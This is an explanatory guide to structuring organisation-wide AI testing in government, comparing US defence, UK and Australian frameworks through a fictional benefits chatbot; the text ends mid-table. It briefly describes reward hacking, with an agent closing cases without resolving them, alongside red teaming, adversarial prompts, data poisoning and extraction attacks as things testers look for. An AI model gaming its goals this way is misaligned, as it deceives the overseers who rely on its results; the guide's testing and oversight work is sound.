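# How government agencies structure organisation-wide testing of AI systems, including red teaming

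## What is an organisation-wide AI testing strategy, and why does AI need one?

An organisation-wide AI testing strategy is a document that sets out what a government agency tests in the AI systems it builds, buys and runs, who does the testing, to what standard, and with what people and money. Each system then has its own test plan, which applies the strategy to that system. Government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have published guidance on this work, and the guidance in all three countries recommends testing throughout a system's life instead of once before launch. Testing includes AI red teaming, in which authorised people or tools try to make a system fail or cause harm.

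A fictional benefits agency puts a chatbot on its website. Claimants ask it questions, such as whether a part-time job will reduce their housing support, and it replies in plain language. The chatbot uses a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request), which the agency rents from a supplier. With each question, the model receives standing instructions written by agency staff and passages that a search tool picks from the agency's pages of benefit rules. The chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from Britain's Central Digital and Data Office, describes a similar real service, GOV.UK Chat, an experiment that uses generative AI to help people find their way through more than 700,000 pages of government content.

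### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

US agencies often combine these four terms as TEVV, but each refers to a different activity. Testing produces evidence about how a system behaves, and evaluation interprets that evidence against the system's purpose. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* makes the same distinction, describing tests as measurements and evaluations as assessments. If testers put 500 questions to the benefits chatbot and count 460 correct answers, they have tested it. Evaluating it means judging whether 92 per cent is good enough when a wrong answer may cost a claimant money.

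Verifying a system means checking that it matches its specification, while validating it means checking that it suits its intended use. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses definitions that engineers first wrote for simulations. Verification compares a model with its developer's description and specifications, and validation compares it with the real world for a specific use. The chatbot could pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the specification requires every answer to cite a current page of rules and appear within five seconds, an answer could meet both requirements and still leave a claimant with little English unsure whether to apply.

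The terms in TEVV do not have fully settled definitions. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for a step in training that uses held-back data to tune the model, so a supplier's "validation accuracy" may tell an agency little about whether the system suits its purpose. CDDO uses "evaluation" in two senses within one post, for interpreting evidence and for examining the AI model as opposed to the rest of the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for comments on the definitions in its draft "TEVV-Athlon" framework for assessing AI systems, and on a map of the concepts in its *Outline* of a proposed TEVV standard. An agency that writes a strategy has to fix its own definitions first, or its teams will report different things under the same word.

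### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is everything needed to give a claimant an answer: the model, the instructions, the search tool, the pages of rules and the website. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Governance Framework* makes a similar distinction, using "model" for things like large language models and "system" for any in-house solution that integrates a form of AI.

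The distinction matters because a good model can be part of a faulty system. If a chatbot's search tool fetches last year's payment rates, the model will repeat them, and testing the model alone will not reveal the fault. It is also fairly common for software buyers to rely too heavily on a supplier's benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the scores describe how the model performed under the supplier's conditions, without the agency's instructions or documents. CDDO therefore asks for both system testing, which covers infrastructure, connections and interfaces, and model evaluation, which covers quality attributes such as fairness.

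In *Evaluate*, the testing stage of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for government AI, formal testing begins only when an agency has given the "system under test" a formal version. This testing determines whether the system goes live. An agency that buys a system or component may first have to install it and connect it to its own environment. For the chatbot, a version would have to record the model, the instructions, the search settings and the date of the rule pages. Changing any of these produces a different system under test, even if the web page looks the same.

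### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Some AI needs no new testing methods. The Department of Defense regards systems that follow rules written by people as ["just software"], with the usual difficulties of testing software. The benefits agency might run a calculator of this kind, with a savings limit of 10,000. If a tester tries 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 and the result changes where it should, they can reasonably trust the results for other amounts, because a programmer wrote one rule to cover them all. Testers can't rely on this with machine learning, because the model derives its own procedure from examples and nobody can read that procedure from its millions or billions of parameters.

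The simplest difficulty is that a non-deterministic system may give different outputs for the same input, as the Australian standard warns. Language models usually choose each next word by a weighted random draw, so two claimants who type the same question may read different answers. If the chatbot answers a question correctly 95 times in 100, a tester who asks it once will probably record a pass. But if the same rate held across all its traffic, the chatbot would give 500 wrong answers a week.

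A deeper problem is that a small change in input can sharply change the output, which the Department of Defense guidebook calls brittleness. A claimant who writes "I work Saturdays now" may get a very different answer from one who writes "I have started working on Saturdays". For most machine learning, no theory predicts where these abrupt changes occur, and they may turn up anywhere in the range of inputs, well away from the unusual cases a tester would think to try. In physical systems, engineers know where to expect them: an aircraft behaves differently near the speed of sound, and a voice call becomes awkward as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

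This undermines a standard shortcut in testing. Testers normally measure a system under a range of conditions and estimate how it behaves between them. The estimate holds only if behaviour changes smoothly. The Department of Defense warns that, for machine learning, this approach tends to overestimate how predictable the system is and to miss its worst behaviour.

The agency also cannot test everything. If twelve yes-or-no facts decide a claimant's entitlement, they can combine in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Twenty wordings of each case make 81,920 questions, and asking each question ten times, to catch variation between answers, produces 819,200 answers to mark. A benefits expert who spent two minutes on each answer would need about 27,300 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work. Software can mark the answers faster, but it cannot list every way people will ask, and this count leaves out spelling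 mistakes, follow-up questions and other languages.

Testers must therefore sample, and an average over the sample can mislead. Suppose the chatbot answers 98 per cent of its questions correctly, which leaves 200 wrong answers a week. If the errors are spread at random, most groups of claimants get a fairly reliable service. But if all 200 are in answers to people who care for a disabled relative, the chatbot may fail those carers every time they ask, while the average stays at 98 per cent. For this reason the Department of Defense expects testers to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods. A broad sample can estimate the average, but to find the worst cases testers have to search for them deliberately, using each result to choose the next attempt.

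AI systems are also harder to test because their behaviour and inputs can change over time. An ordinary program stays the same until somebody changes it or something it relies on. An AI system that learns while in use can change its behaviour without a formal update, and the Digital Transformation Agency wants the developer or supplier to confirm whether a system does this. Even a system that does not learn in use needs more regression testing (repeating earlier tests after each change to check that nothing has broken) than conventional software, because a small change in data or parameters can have large effects. Old test results also become less reliable through drift, a gradual change in inputs or behaviour. For example, when the government introduces a new benefit, claimants will ask the chatbot questions that no tester tried.

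The Department of Defense goes further than the Australians by calling fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". That seems too strong for a chatbot whose owner can still freeze a version long enough to test it. But the two positions are compatible if an agency treats a test result as evidence about one version on one date and keeps monitoring the system afterwards.

Most of the American argument is based on experience with systems that classify images or control machines. The 2025 guidebook covers generative AI only briefly and leaves fuller treatment to later editions. But it does identify a problem directly relevant to the chatbot, which is that people use generative models for tasks their developers never trained them to do. Claimants will ask about tax, immigration or a family dispute, so the testers have to find out which of these the chatbot handles reliably and which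 it should decline.

### One strategy, many test plans

Nobody can test such a system completely, so somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. If every project team decides alone, an agency with forty AI systems may end up with forty different standards. The strategy sets what should not vary between projects, such as the meaning of terms, the minimum evidence for a given level of risk and who may approve a release. The chatbot's test plan covers the rest, including which version the team will test, which 500 questions it will ask, who marks the answers and what score counts as a pass.

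Perhaps the largest gain from an organisation-wide strategy is that test results can be compared. Suppose one team reports a score of 94 per cent on 50 questions that it wrote itself, and another reports 88 per cent on 500 questions from call-centre records. A senior official who can fund only one of the two systems can't tell from these figures which is better, and it may well be the one with the lower score. Common rules for choosing questions and marking answers would let the official compare the two results.

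Shared standards also save each team from writing its own from scratch. In Britain, the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of people who work on testing in public bodies, wrote *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a baseline testing framework that any department can adapt. It covers systems that public bodies buy as well as those they develop. The Ministry of Justice refers its teams to the framework for testing requirements. According to NHSBSA's *Testing AI*, testers at the NHS Business Services Authority, which runs support services for the health service in England, are considering building their own framework on it. This is evidence that public bodies find a shared framework useful, but not yet that their systems fail less often.

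Agencies also need a strategy because specialists are scarce. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. This is indirect evidence, because those posts are for oversight rather than hands-on testing. Still, an agency that can't fill ten central posts is unlikely to find an AI tester for every project. A strategy allows it to assign the few testers it has to the projects where a failure would do most harm.

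An organisation-wide strategy works better as a common minimum, to which each plan adds the tests its system needs, than as one list of tests for every system. A rule-based calculator, a fraud-prediction model and a generative chatbot need different tests, and CDDO accepts that there is no single way to test AI. A single list would waste effort on the calculator and probably still miss the chatbot's worst answers. The Department of Defense adds that a wider scope of testing can raise costs and lengthen schedules. The strategy also relies on ordinary testing skills, and the Australian standard assumes that agencies already know how to manage tests and how to test traditional software.

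### The bodies behind the guidance

The US Department of Defense's office for developmental testing published the guidebook. The office states on its website that it has no formally approved policy on AI testing yet, and it refers testers to the guidebook and other emerging guidance. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads AI deployment across the department and has written its own testing frameworks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the deputy secretary moved the CDAO in August 2025 into the organisation of the under secretary for research and engineering, which also contains the testing office.

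Three other American bodies matter to civilian agencies:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, issues the memoranda that tell federal agencies how to govern their use of AI.
- NIST writes standards and voluntary guidance. NIST intends its draft TEVV standard as a general framework for organisations and leaves specific methods out. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists a task group on that draft.
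- The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the government and runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. NIST has an agreement with GSA to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, so one round of evaluation could inform many agencies.

NIST's AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and now appears on its website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It mainly evaluates companies' models, with a focus on national security, but it also develops evaluation methods with other federal agencies.

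The latest name comes from an executive order of September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", and agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their non-statutory documents. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that its existing programmes continue. The Department of Defense also uses the title Department of War. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explained that the order adopts the existing legal definition of AI and that federal websites still mix the two terms. An agency's testing strategy must therefore cover the same systems as before, and most testing guidance still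 uses the older names.

Outside the United States, the Cross-Government Testing Community held a workshop on AI testing in March 2025 and published a trial version of its framework that June. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises the federal government on digital services and sets standards for them. One of these is the AI standard, whose testing stage applies to formal tests before a system goes live.

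## What does the strategy contain?

An agency writing its first AI testing strategy can start from three published guides for people who plan tests: the US defence frameworks, the British testing framework and the testing stage of Australia's AI standard. The agency still has to turn this guidance into commitments, each with a named person, a date and a budget.

The term "test and evaluation strategy" can be misleading, because in the US Department of Defense it means a planning document for a single programme, such as the purchase of one aircraft or one software system. Other organisations would call this a test plan. The department's organisation-wide layer is the common guidance that testers use when they write that document for each programme.

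### The US defence model

CDAO (2024) announced four testing frameworks in May 2024 and described them as a first step, with guidebooks and more technical material to follow. The Department of Defense then carried them into its guidebook for developmental testing (the testing that takes place while engineers are still building a system). Each framework covers one area:

- Model testing examines the AI model and its data on their own.
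- Systems integration testing examines what happens when engineers connect the model to other software and hardware.
- Human-systems integration testing examines how people work with the system, including whether they trust it as much as its performance deserves.
- Operational testing examines the system under realistic working conditions.

For the benefits chatbot, model testing would cover the rented language model's answers to a set of questions, and integration testing would add the search tool, the pages of rules and the website. Human-systems testing would show whether claimants know when to doubt an answer. Operational testing would test the finished service with real claimants on a busy Monday. The four areas overlap, and testers should not treat them as consecutive stages.

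Model testing follows the same process regardless of how the model learns. Testers plan the tests, select and clean the data, test the model and keep records throughout. At a minimum, the records cover the model, the sources of its data, how developers prepared that data, the modelling techniques and the measures of performance. An agency that rents a language model can probably complete only part of these records, because the supplier holds the training data.

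Integration testing has two entry conditions. The rest of the system must be stable, and the AI component must have finished its own tests. Engineers then connect the parts in small steps and test after each one, because components that work separately can behave unexpectedly together. If the chatbot's team added a new search tool and a translation service on the same day and accuracy fell, they would struggle to tell which change was responsible. The CDAO framework contains five integration activities:

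- Functionality testing checks that the system does its intended work and meets its requirements with the parts connected.
- Reliability testing estimates the probability that the system will perform a function successfully, under stated conditions and for a stated time.
- Security testing looks for weaknesses, including those that let an attacker move from one component to another.
- Compatibility testing checks that components work together and behave consistently on different operating systems and in different environments.
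- Interoperability testing checks that components work independently and communicate properly, including after one of them changes version.

Compatibility and interoperability overlap so much that a civilian agency could reasonably merge them. Reliability needs more thought than it does for a machine. An AI component doesn't wear out, but drift may make a reliability figure measured at launch inaccurate a year later.

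The CDAO also identified five challenges in operational testing. Most of them affect any complex system, and AI makes them worse.

The first problem is that AI systems need more tests than conventional ones, and many programmes lack the time, money or staff to run them. The CDAO's suggestions include automating tests and focusing on unusual cases and on conditions with little training data.

Performance in the field is also difficult to predict from test results. A model trained on unrepresentative data may still look effective if the test data is unrealistic in the same way. Suppose agency staff write both the examples developers use to tune the chatbot and the questions testers use to mark it. Both sets will probably consist of tidy, complete sentences. Claimants typing on their phones will write differently, so a high score would be weak evidence that the chatbot serves them well.

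The remaining challenges are to work out which inputs cause which results, to detect new kinds of attack, and to track drift. Testers who understand what causes a system's results can predict its behaviour in cases they never tried, but the inner workings of many models are too obscure for this. An assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim about a system, partly addresses the problem by helping testers narrow down the ways the system might fail. The new attacks include data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and extraction, in which someone queries a model repeatedly to recover sensitive information. To track drift, the CDAO recommends continuous measurement after launch, with thresholds that trigger intervention.

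These areas and challenges tell testers what to think about. The contents of the planning document are more specific. When the Department of Defense wrote the guidebook, it took the following list from an instruction that it had not yet issued:

- a summary of the test programme, with a master schedule;
- test events for performance, interoperability, reliability and cybersecurity;
- the infrastructure and tools that the tests need, such as simulations, and a plan for checking that those tools are themselves sound;
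- complete estimates of the resources for all the testing;
- an Integrated Decision Support Key, which is a table of expected decisions and the information that each one needs.

The decision table may be the most useful item for a civilian agency to copy. The chatbot's team might enter three decisions: whether to open the service to 500 claimants, whether to open it to everyone, and whether to replace the language model with a newer one. Next to each, they would write which results the responsible official needs to see and by when. The team can then add tests for any decision that lacks one while there is still time, and consider dropping planned tests that inform no decision.

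The schedule is harder to write than a conventional one, which assumes that planners know every piece of work in advance and that the team will do each piece once. Developers of machine-learning systems usually train several models before one is good enough, so teams have to repeat the same tests. The department therefore advises planners to mark each test as a single event, a repeated event or a nearly continuous assessment. Programmes also have to keep paying for test teams and tools that they would normally scale back once a system was in use.

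Contracts can undermine the testing strategy. The department warns that standard clauses on "data" may not cover the data that developers used to train and test a model, and that clauses on "software" may not cover the model itself. An agency that signs a contract with these gaps may have no right to the material its testers need.

Most of the American model is advice, but operational testing has firmer rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how systems withstand and deliver attacks.

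### The British model

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the framework from Britain's Cross-Government Testing Community, is easier to apply to ordinary public services. It has four main parts: 11 principles that guide the choice of tests, 21 quality attributes that the tests must establish, a seven-phase lifecycle that shows when to test for them, and nine testing modules that describe the tests.

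Some of the principles would suit any software. Teams should test in realistic conditions, match their effort to the risk, measure speed and capacity as well as accuracy, and build in quality from the start. The others deal with problems that are more acute in AI. Teams should examine the data, how the system behaves when it runs unattended, the effects of change over time, and whether people can understand the outputs. They should treat ethical harms as risks that a test can detect, look for unintended behaviour, and check that the system fails safely.

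The 21 quality attributes fall into four themes:

- Six mostly concern possible harm: autonomy, fairness, safety, ethical compliance, security, and side effects.
- Four concern accountability to others: transparency, explainability, accountability and compliance.
- Five concern performance and upkeep: functional suitability, performance efficiency, reliability, maintainability and evolution, which is the ability to improve with experience.
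- Six concern how well the system fits its users, data and surroundings: usability, accessibility, compatibility, portability, adaptability and data correctness.

Each attribute has a short note on how to test it. For accessibility, teams check every interface against level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2, the international rules for making web pages usable by disabled people. Some other notes leave more to judgement. For example, teams test ethical compliance with checklists and a review by an ethics panel.

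The lifecycle runs through planning and design, data preparation, model development, validation and verification, operational readiness, deployment, and monitoring. A project team might most easily overlook operational readiness, because the system already appears to work by then. Before launch, the team has to show that staff can override the AI, shut it down and reverse its decisions. The team must also be able to measure how often staff override the AI and how long a shutdown takes. For example, a benefits agency might need to shut down a chatbot that starts giving wrong payment rates on a Friday evening.

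The nine modules cover these kinds of testing:

1. data and input validation
2. functionality
3. bias and fairness
4. explainability and transparency
5. robustness and adversarial testing, which covers stress, uncertainty and attack
6. performance and efficiency
7. system and integration testing
8. user acceptance testing and ethical review
9. continuous monitoring and improvement

A team decides how much weight to give each module based on the system's risk and the type of AI. The framework distinguishes four types, and the benefits agency could have a system of each type.

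Its rule-based calculator needs mostly functionality testing. The framework's example is a rule that grants eligibility if income is below £20,000 and savings are below £5,000. A tester has to combine three incomes (£19,999, £20,000 and £20,001) with three levels of savings (£4,999, £5,000 and £5,001), which makes nine boundary cases. Only the lowest income with the lowest savings should qualify. The tester also tries missing and invalid entries. A system this simple may not need elaborate adversarial testing, but the team still has to check that the web page is accessible and passes the right figures to the payment system.

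A model that predicts fraud needs much more work on data and fairness. Testers check its functionality statistically, by running it on cases that developers held back from training and counting each kind of error separately. A single accuracy figure can be useless, because if 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is right 99 per cent of the time. In the fairness module, testers then compare errors between groups of claimants, and both technical and legal staff should review the results. If a difference remains, someone has to consciously accept it and record the reason.

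Testing the generative chatbot relies more on human judgement and deliberate attempts to make it fail. Testers can automatically score its answers against reference texts, but people also need to mark them for correctness, tone and relevance. Testers also send adversarial prompts, which are messages that try to draw out an unsafe or irrelevant reply. User acceptance testing matters more than for the calculator, because a claimant who misreads a correct answer can still lose money.

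The agency might later build an agent, an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision, and let it update claimants' records. Testers would then have to examine what the agent does as well as what it writes. They would put it in unfamiliar situations, check that staff can stop it, and look for reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing the intended work. The framework gives the example of a cleaning robot that stays near its charging dock to exploit the scoring. Similarly, an agent with a target for closing cases might close them without resolving them. Integrating and monitoring the agent would also take more effort, because each action passes through other systems and the agent's behaviour can change as it interacts with them.

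The framework is "not a checklist or a rigid standard", so two teams with similar chatbots could choose different tests. A department that adopts the framework should therefore decide centrally which modules to require for each type of system.

### The Australian model

Australia's model is stricter about which tests an agency may leave out. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard*, released in July 2025 (Pollock, 2025, *Govt use of AI now guided by technical standard*), contains 42 statements covering a system's life from design to decommissioning. Each statement has one or more criteria. Agencies must satisfy the "required" criteria to meet the standard and should satisfy the "recommended" ones.

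Statements 26 to 30 make up the testing stage, Evaluate. They contain 19 criteria, of which 15 are required and four are recommended.

| Statement | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| 26. Adapt testing strategies and practices | Reduce bias in the testing process; define how to judge whether a test has passed | Define how to measure test coverage; define a strategy for adequate testing |
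| 27. Test for specified behaviour | Have people verify the test design; test functional performance, human control, explainability, calibration and logging | No recommended criteria |
| 28. Test for safety, robustness and reliability | Test speed and use of computing resources; test safety measures with harmful inputs and deliberate faults; test reliability under stress | Carry out adversarial (red team) testing |
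| 29. Test for conformance and compliance | Check compliance with law and policy; check code against coding standards; test for known vulnerabilities | No recommended criteria |
| 30. Test for intended and unintended consequences | Run acceptance and scenario tests with a diverse group of users | Run robust regression tests |

Under the first statement, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, an agency can reduce bias by using test data that developers have not seen, choosing test subjects who did not help build the system, and giving testers some independence from developers. Testers can also write test cases from the requirements before anyone builds the model, so that they don't unconsciously design tests around what it already does well.

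An agency could skip all four recommended criteria and still meet the standard. It would then have no measure of how much of the system it had tested. The standard would still require people to check the test design for completeness, but they would do so by judgement. The agency would also have done no red teaming. The required tests for harmful inputs and known vulnerabilities partly overlap with red teaming, but they are less likely to reveal a new weakness that only a persistent attacker would find. An agency's own strategy should probably make red teaming compulsory for a chatbot that anyone on the internet can use.

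It is odd that the agency recommends regression testing but doesn't require it, since it considers this testing more important for AI than for ordinary software. A required criterion in the monitoring stage partly makes up for this, because agencies must test periodically after deployment. But a periodic test may come months after the change that caused a fault.

The criteria marked "must" are also weaker than they appear, because the explanatory notes, which contain most of the practical methods, are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise. The criterion on human control, for example, is a single sentence that gives no method. An agency could meet it by pressing the off switch once, or by running a week of exercises in which staff try to catch and correct bad decisions.

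How far the testing stage applies depends on who built the system. It applies fully when an agency builds a system itself or combines a ready-made model with its own instructions and documents, as with the chatbot. It applies conditionally when an outside company largely builds and manages the product, and the agency may need the supplier's agreement to do some of the work. The standard does not cover incidental features, such as a grammar checker in office software. An agency that fine-tunes a supplier's model, by training it further on the agency's own data, takes over the supplier's responsibility for applying the standard.

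In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) extended the standard with its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The original statements remain in force, and the Digital Transformation Agency expects agencies working with AI agents to apply both documents. In testing, agencies must check how agents respond to unexpected inputs and situations. This includes checking that agents stay within their access permissions, that people can trace the agents' decisions, and that the agents remain efficient as tasks grow more complex. After launch, agencies must monitor both individual agents and the whole group, since a fault may arise from the way several agents interact.

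The addendum suggests letting agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning. This may catch slips, but an agent that misinterpreted a benefit rule the first time could easily do so again when checking. A strategy should treat such self-checks as part of the system under test, not as test evidence.

The technical standard refers to "agencies that adopt the standard", which suggests that adoption is optional. The addendum is best-practice guidance, even though its criteria use the word "must". The government's separate policy on responsible AI use does contain mandatory requirements. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set 15 June 2026 as the start date for the first new requirement and December 2026 for the other new ones.

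### How the three models compare

| | US defence | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Mostly guidance, with a separate manual on operational testing | Voluntary baseline that departments can adapt | Required and recommended criteria for agencies that adopt the standard |
| Unit tested | Model, integrated system, people using it, and the system in realistic use | Whole system, with separate evaluation of the model | Whole system, in a fixed version |
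| Lifecycle coverage | Early research through to use in the field | Seven phases, from planning to monitoring and retirement | Eight stages, from design to decommissioning, with formal testing in one of them |
| Generative AI and agents | Fuller treatment of generative AI left to later editions; autonomy considered mainly in defence systems | Both included as separate types, with their own test methods | Generative AI in the main standard; agents in the 2026 addendum |
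| Main gaps | Little on rule-based or generative systems | No compulsory tests or fixed pass marks | Red teaming, coverage and regression testing only recommended; risk assessment and procurement left to other guidance |

The three models also differ in what they count as AI. The benefits calculator is one of the four types in the British framework. The Department of Defense leaves systems of this kind to standard software testing. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard excludes robotic process automation and scripts that a person could repeat by hand, so it would probably exclude the calculator. An agency has to decide what it counts as AI and write that down, because otherwise a team could avoid the strategy by describing its system as automation.

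There is little evidence on which model works best. The Digital Transformation Agency assessed its standard against a range of real government uses, from proofs of concept to live systems, and found that its applicability varied with who had built each part of a system. The agency did not measure whether following the standard helped agencies catch more faults. The choice between the models therefore rests on their content, and an agency can combine them without much difficulty.

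### A skeleton strategy

In all three models, teams choose their measures of success before formal testing begins and keep test data separate from development data. They test both the AI model and the system around it, involve real users, try to make the system fail, keep records, and continue to monitor the system after launch.

The models differ in how well they cover the other components. The American guidance covers schedules, resources, contracts and the link between tests and decisions most fully. The British framework best explains how to match tests to types of AI, and the Australian standard shows how to separate duties from recommendations. CDAO also asks whether the organisation as a whole has clear signs for when to retire a system, and how it shares test results internally.

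The benefits agency could combine these components in a strategy of about one page:

1. Scope. The strategy covers every AI system that the agency builds, buys or runs, including rule-based systems that help to decide claims. It leaves out incidental features such as grammar checkers.
2. Terms. All teams use the definitions in the agency's glossary.
3. Ownership. The chief digital officer owns the strategy and reviews it every year. Each system has a named owner, who is responsible for its test plan.
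4. Risk. The owner assesses the system's risk before design or purchase. The risk level determines the depth of testing, the independent review and the person who approves release.
5. Minimum tests. Every system must have data, functionality, integration, security, accessibility and user tests. Predictive, generative and agentic systems must also have fairness tests. Generative systems open to the public, and all agents, must have red teaming. A team that omits a test must record the reason.
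6. Evidence. Before formal testing, the team must fix the version, the measures and the pass marks. Testers must use data that the developers have not used.
7. Decisions. Each test plan must list the decisions ahead, the evidence that each one needs and the date.
8. Resources. The head of testing keeps one schedule and one budget for all systems, covering staff, expert markers, tools, computing and repeat tests.
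9. Suppliers. Contracts must give testers access to the system and to the supplier's test results, and must oblige the supplier to announce changes to the model in advance.
10. Records. Teams must file plans, results and findings in one register, in a common format.
11. Live systems. The owner must monitor the system, repeat tests after changes and name someone who can switch it off at any hour.
12. Retirement. The owner must state in advance what results would lead the agency to withdraw the system.

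The clauses on minimum tests and suppliers go beyond what any of the three models requires. An agency with few public-facing systems might reasonably recommend red teaming rather than require it, as the Australians do. The supplier clause is difficult to relax, because a company that changes its model without notice can make the agency's test results out of date.

The resources clause most needs an organisation-wide view, because no project team can see the total testing workload. If an agency has 40 AI systems and retests each of them four times a year, and each retest takes a tester five days, retesting takes 800 days of work a year. With 220 working days per tester, the agency would need nearly four full-time testers for retests alone. If it employs two, the head of testing can retest the riskiest systems every quarter and the others less often, or automate part of the work. Without a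 common schedule, the agency would probably discover the shortage only when tests started running late.

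## Who decides how much testing a system needs, whether it goes live and when it is tested again?

An agency with 40 AI systems and two testers has to choose where those testers spend their time. For each system, including the benefits chatbot, someone must classify the risk, check the evidence, approve the launch and later decide whether a change calls for new tests.

In the United States, the main rules are in OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), which applies across the executive branch except to AI that forms part of a national security system. It replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), which was stricter in several respects. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 contains no replacement for M-25-21. British guidance leaves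 more of these decisions to each department.

### Classifying the risk

OMB uses a single category, high-impact AI, for systems that need a minimum set of safeguards. A system belongs in this category when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
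- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information

OMB also lists 15 groups of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, moving robots that could injure people, and hiring or dismissing federal staff. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted that OMB dropped two uses that were on the 2024 list, election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent.

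The entry on benefits covers people's ability to apply, decisions on their claims and the detection of fraud. The agency's fraud-prediction model is therefore presumed to be high-impact if investigators rely mainly on its output. The chatbot is harder to classify because it decides no claims, but a carer who reads that she does not qualify may never apply. OMB's general definition refers to decisions without specifying whose, so it could cover the carer's decision not to apply, while the list of presumed uses refers to an agency's decisions. Two careful officials could therefore classify the chatbot differently. Treating it as high-impact is safer, because a wrong answer can lead someone to miss out on a benefit without producing a decision she could appeal.

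A recent dispute over hiring shows how the words "principal basis" can affect which AI systems are subject to safeguards. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result has supplied the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates and strongly influence who gets the job without being subject to the safeguards.

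OPM's argument depends on how well officials review the model's output in practice. If a fraud model flags 300 claims a week and one investigator has 35 hours to check them, each claim gets seven minutes, which is probably too little for an independent judgement. The agency could test whether the investigator is judging independently by adding a few invented claims with wrong flags to the queue. If the investigator accepts most of these flags, they are relying on the model, and the agency should treat it as high-impact. OMB allows a high-impact classification with or without human oversight, so oversight alone does not determine the classification.

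The two memoranda also differ on who may decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment of the system in its context. Under M-25-21, another appropriate official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer may reverse the decision at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it.

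British guidance treats risk as a scale. Under *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, teams classify a system by its effect on legal rights and safety, the number of people who use it and the novelty of the technology. A system that helps to decide people's legal position needs exhaustive testing, possibly with an external audit before launch. A tool that corrects typing errors needs lighter checks that still cover every relevant quality attribute. This avoids a weakness in the American approach, since M-25-21 sets no minimum tests for a system just below the high-impact line. But the British framework sets no fixed boundaries between risk levels, so a team in a hurry can easily persuade itself that its system is low-risk.

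Numerical scores make such judgements easier to challenge. Under the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a team scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5 per cent, 3 means 20 to 50 per cent, and 5 means above 80 per cent. The team then compares the result with the department's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk the department is willing to take. The departmental board should ideally approve this risk appetite.

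The chatbot's team might consider the risk that, during its first year, the chatbot gives many claimants outdated payment rates for more than a week. If the team puts the probability at 30 per cent (a likelihood of 3) and the impact at 4, the score is 12. An automatic check that the search tool uses only current pages might bring the probability below 5 per cent and the score down to 4.

The likelihood score depends on how the team words the risk. At 10,000 answers a week, at least one wrong answer is almost certain, so a team that wrote "the chatbot gives a wrong answer" would have to score the likelihood at 5. Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give the same score to risks that few officials would treat alike. An almost certain but trivial fault scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a very unlikely catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5. An agency should therefore set a separate rule for the worst outcomes,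 for example that any risk with an impact of 5 goes to the board whatever its total score.

The benefits agency could combine the American definition with the British scale in three tiers:

| Tier | Example | Testing before launch | Independent review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tool that sorts incoming post by subject | The strategy's minimum tests | Tester from another team reads the report | System owner |
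| Medium | Tool that summarises case notes for staff | Minimum tests, fairness tests and a trial with staff | Reviewer reads the evidence and repeats some tests | Head of the service |
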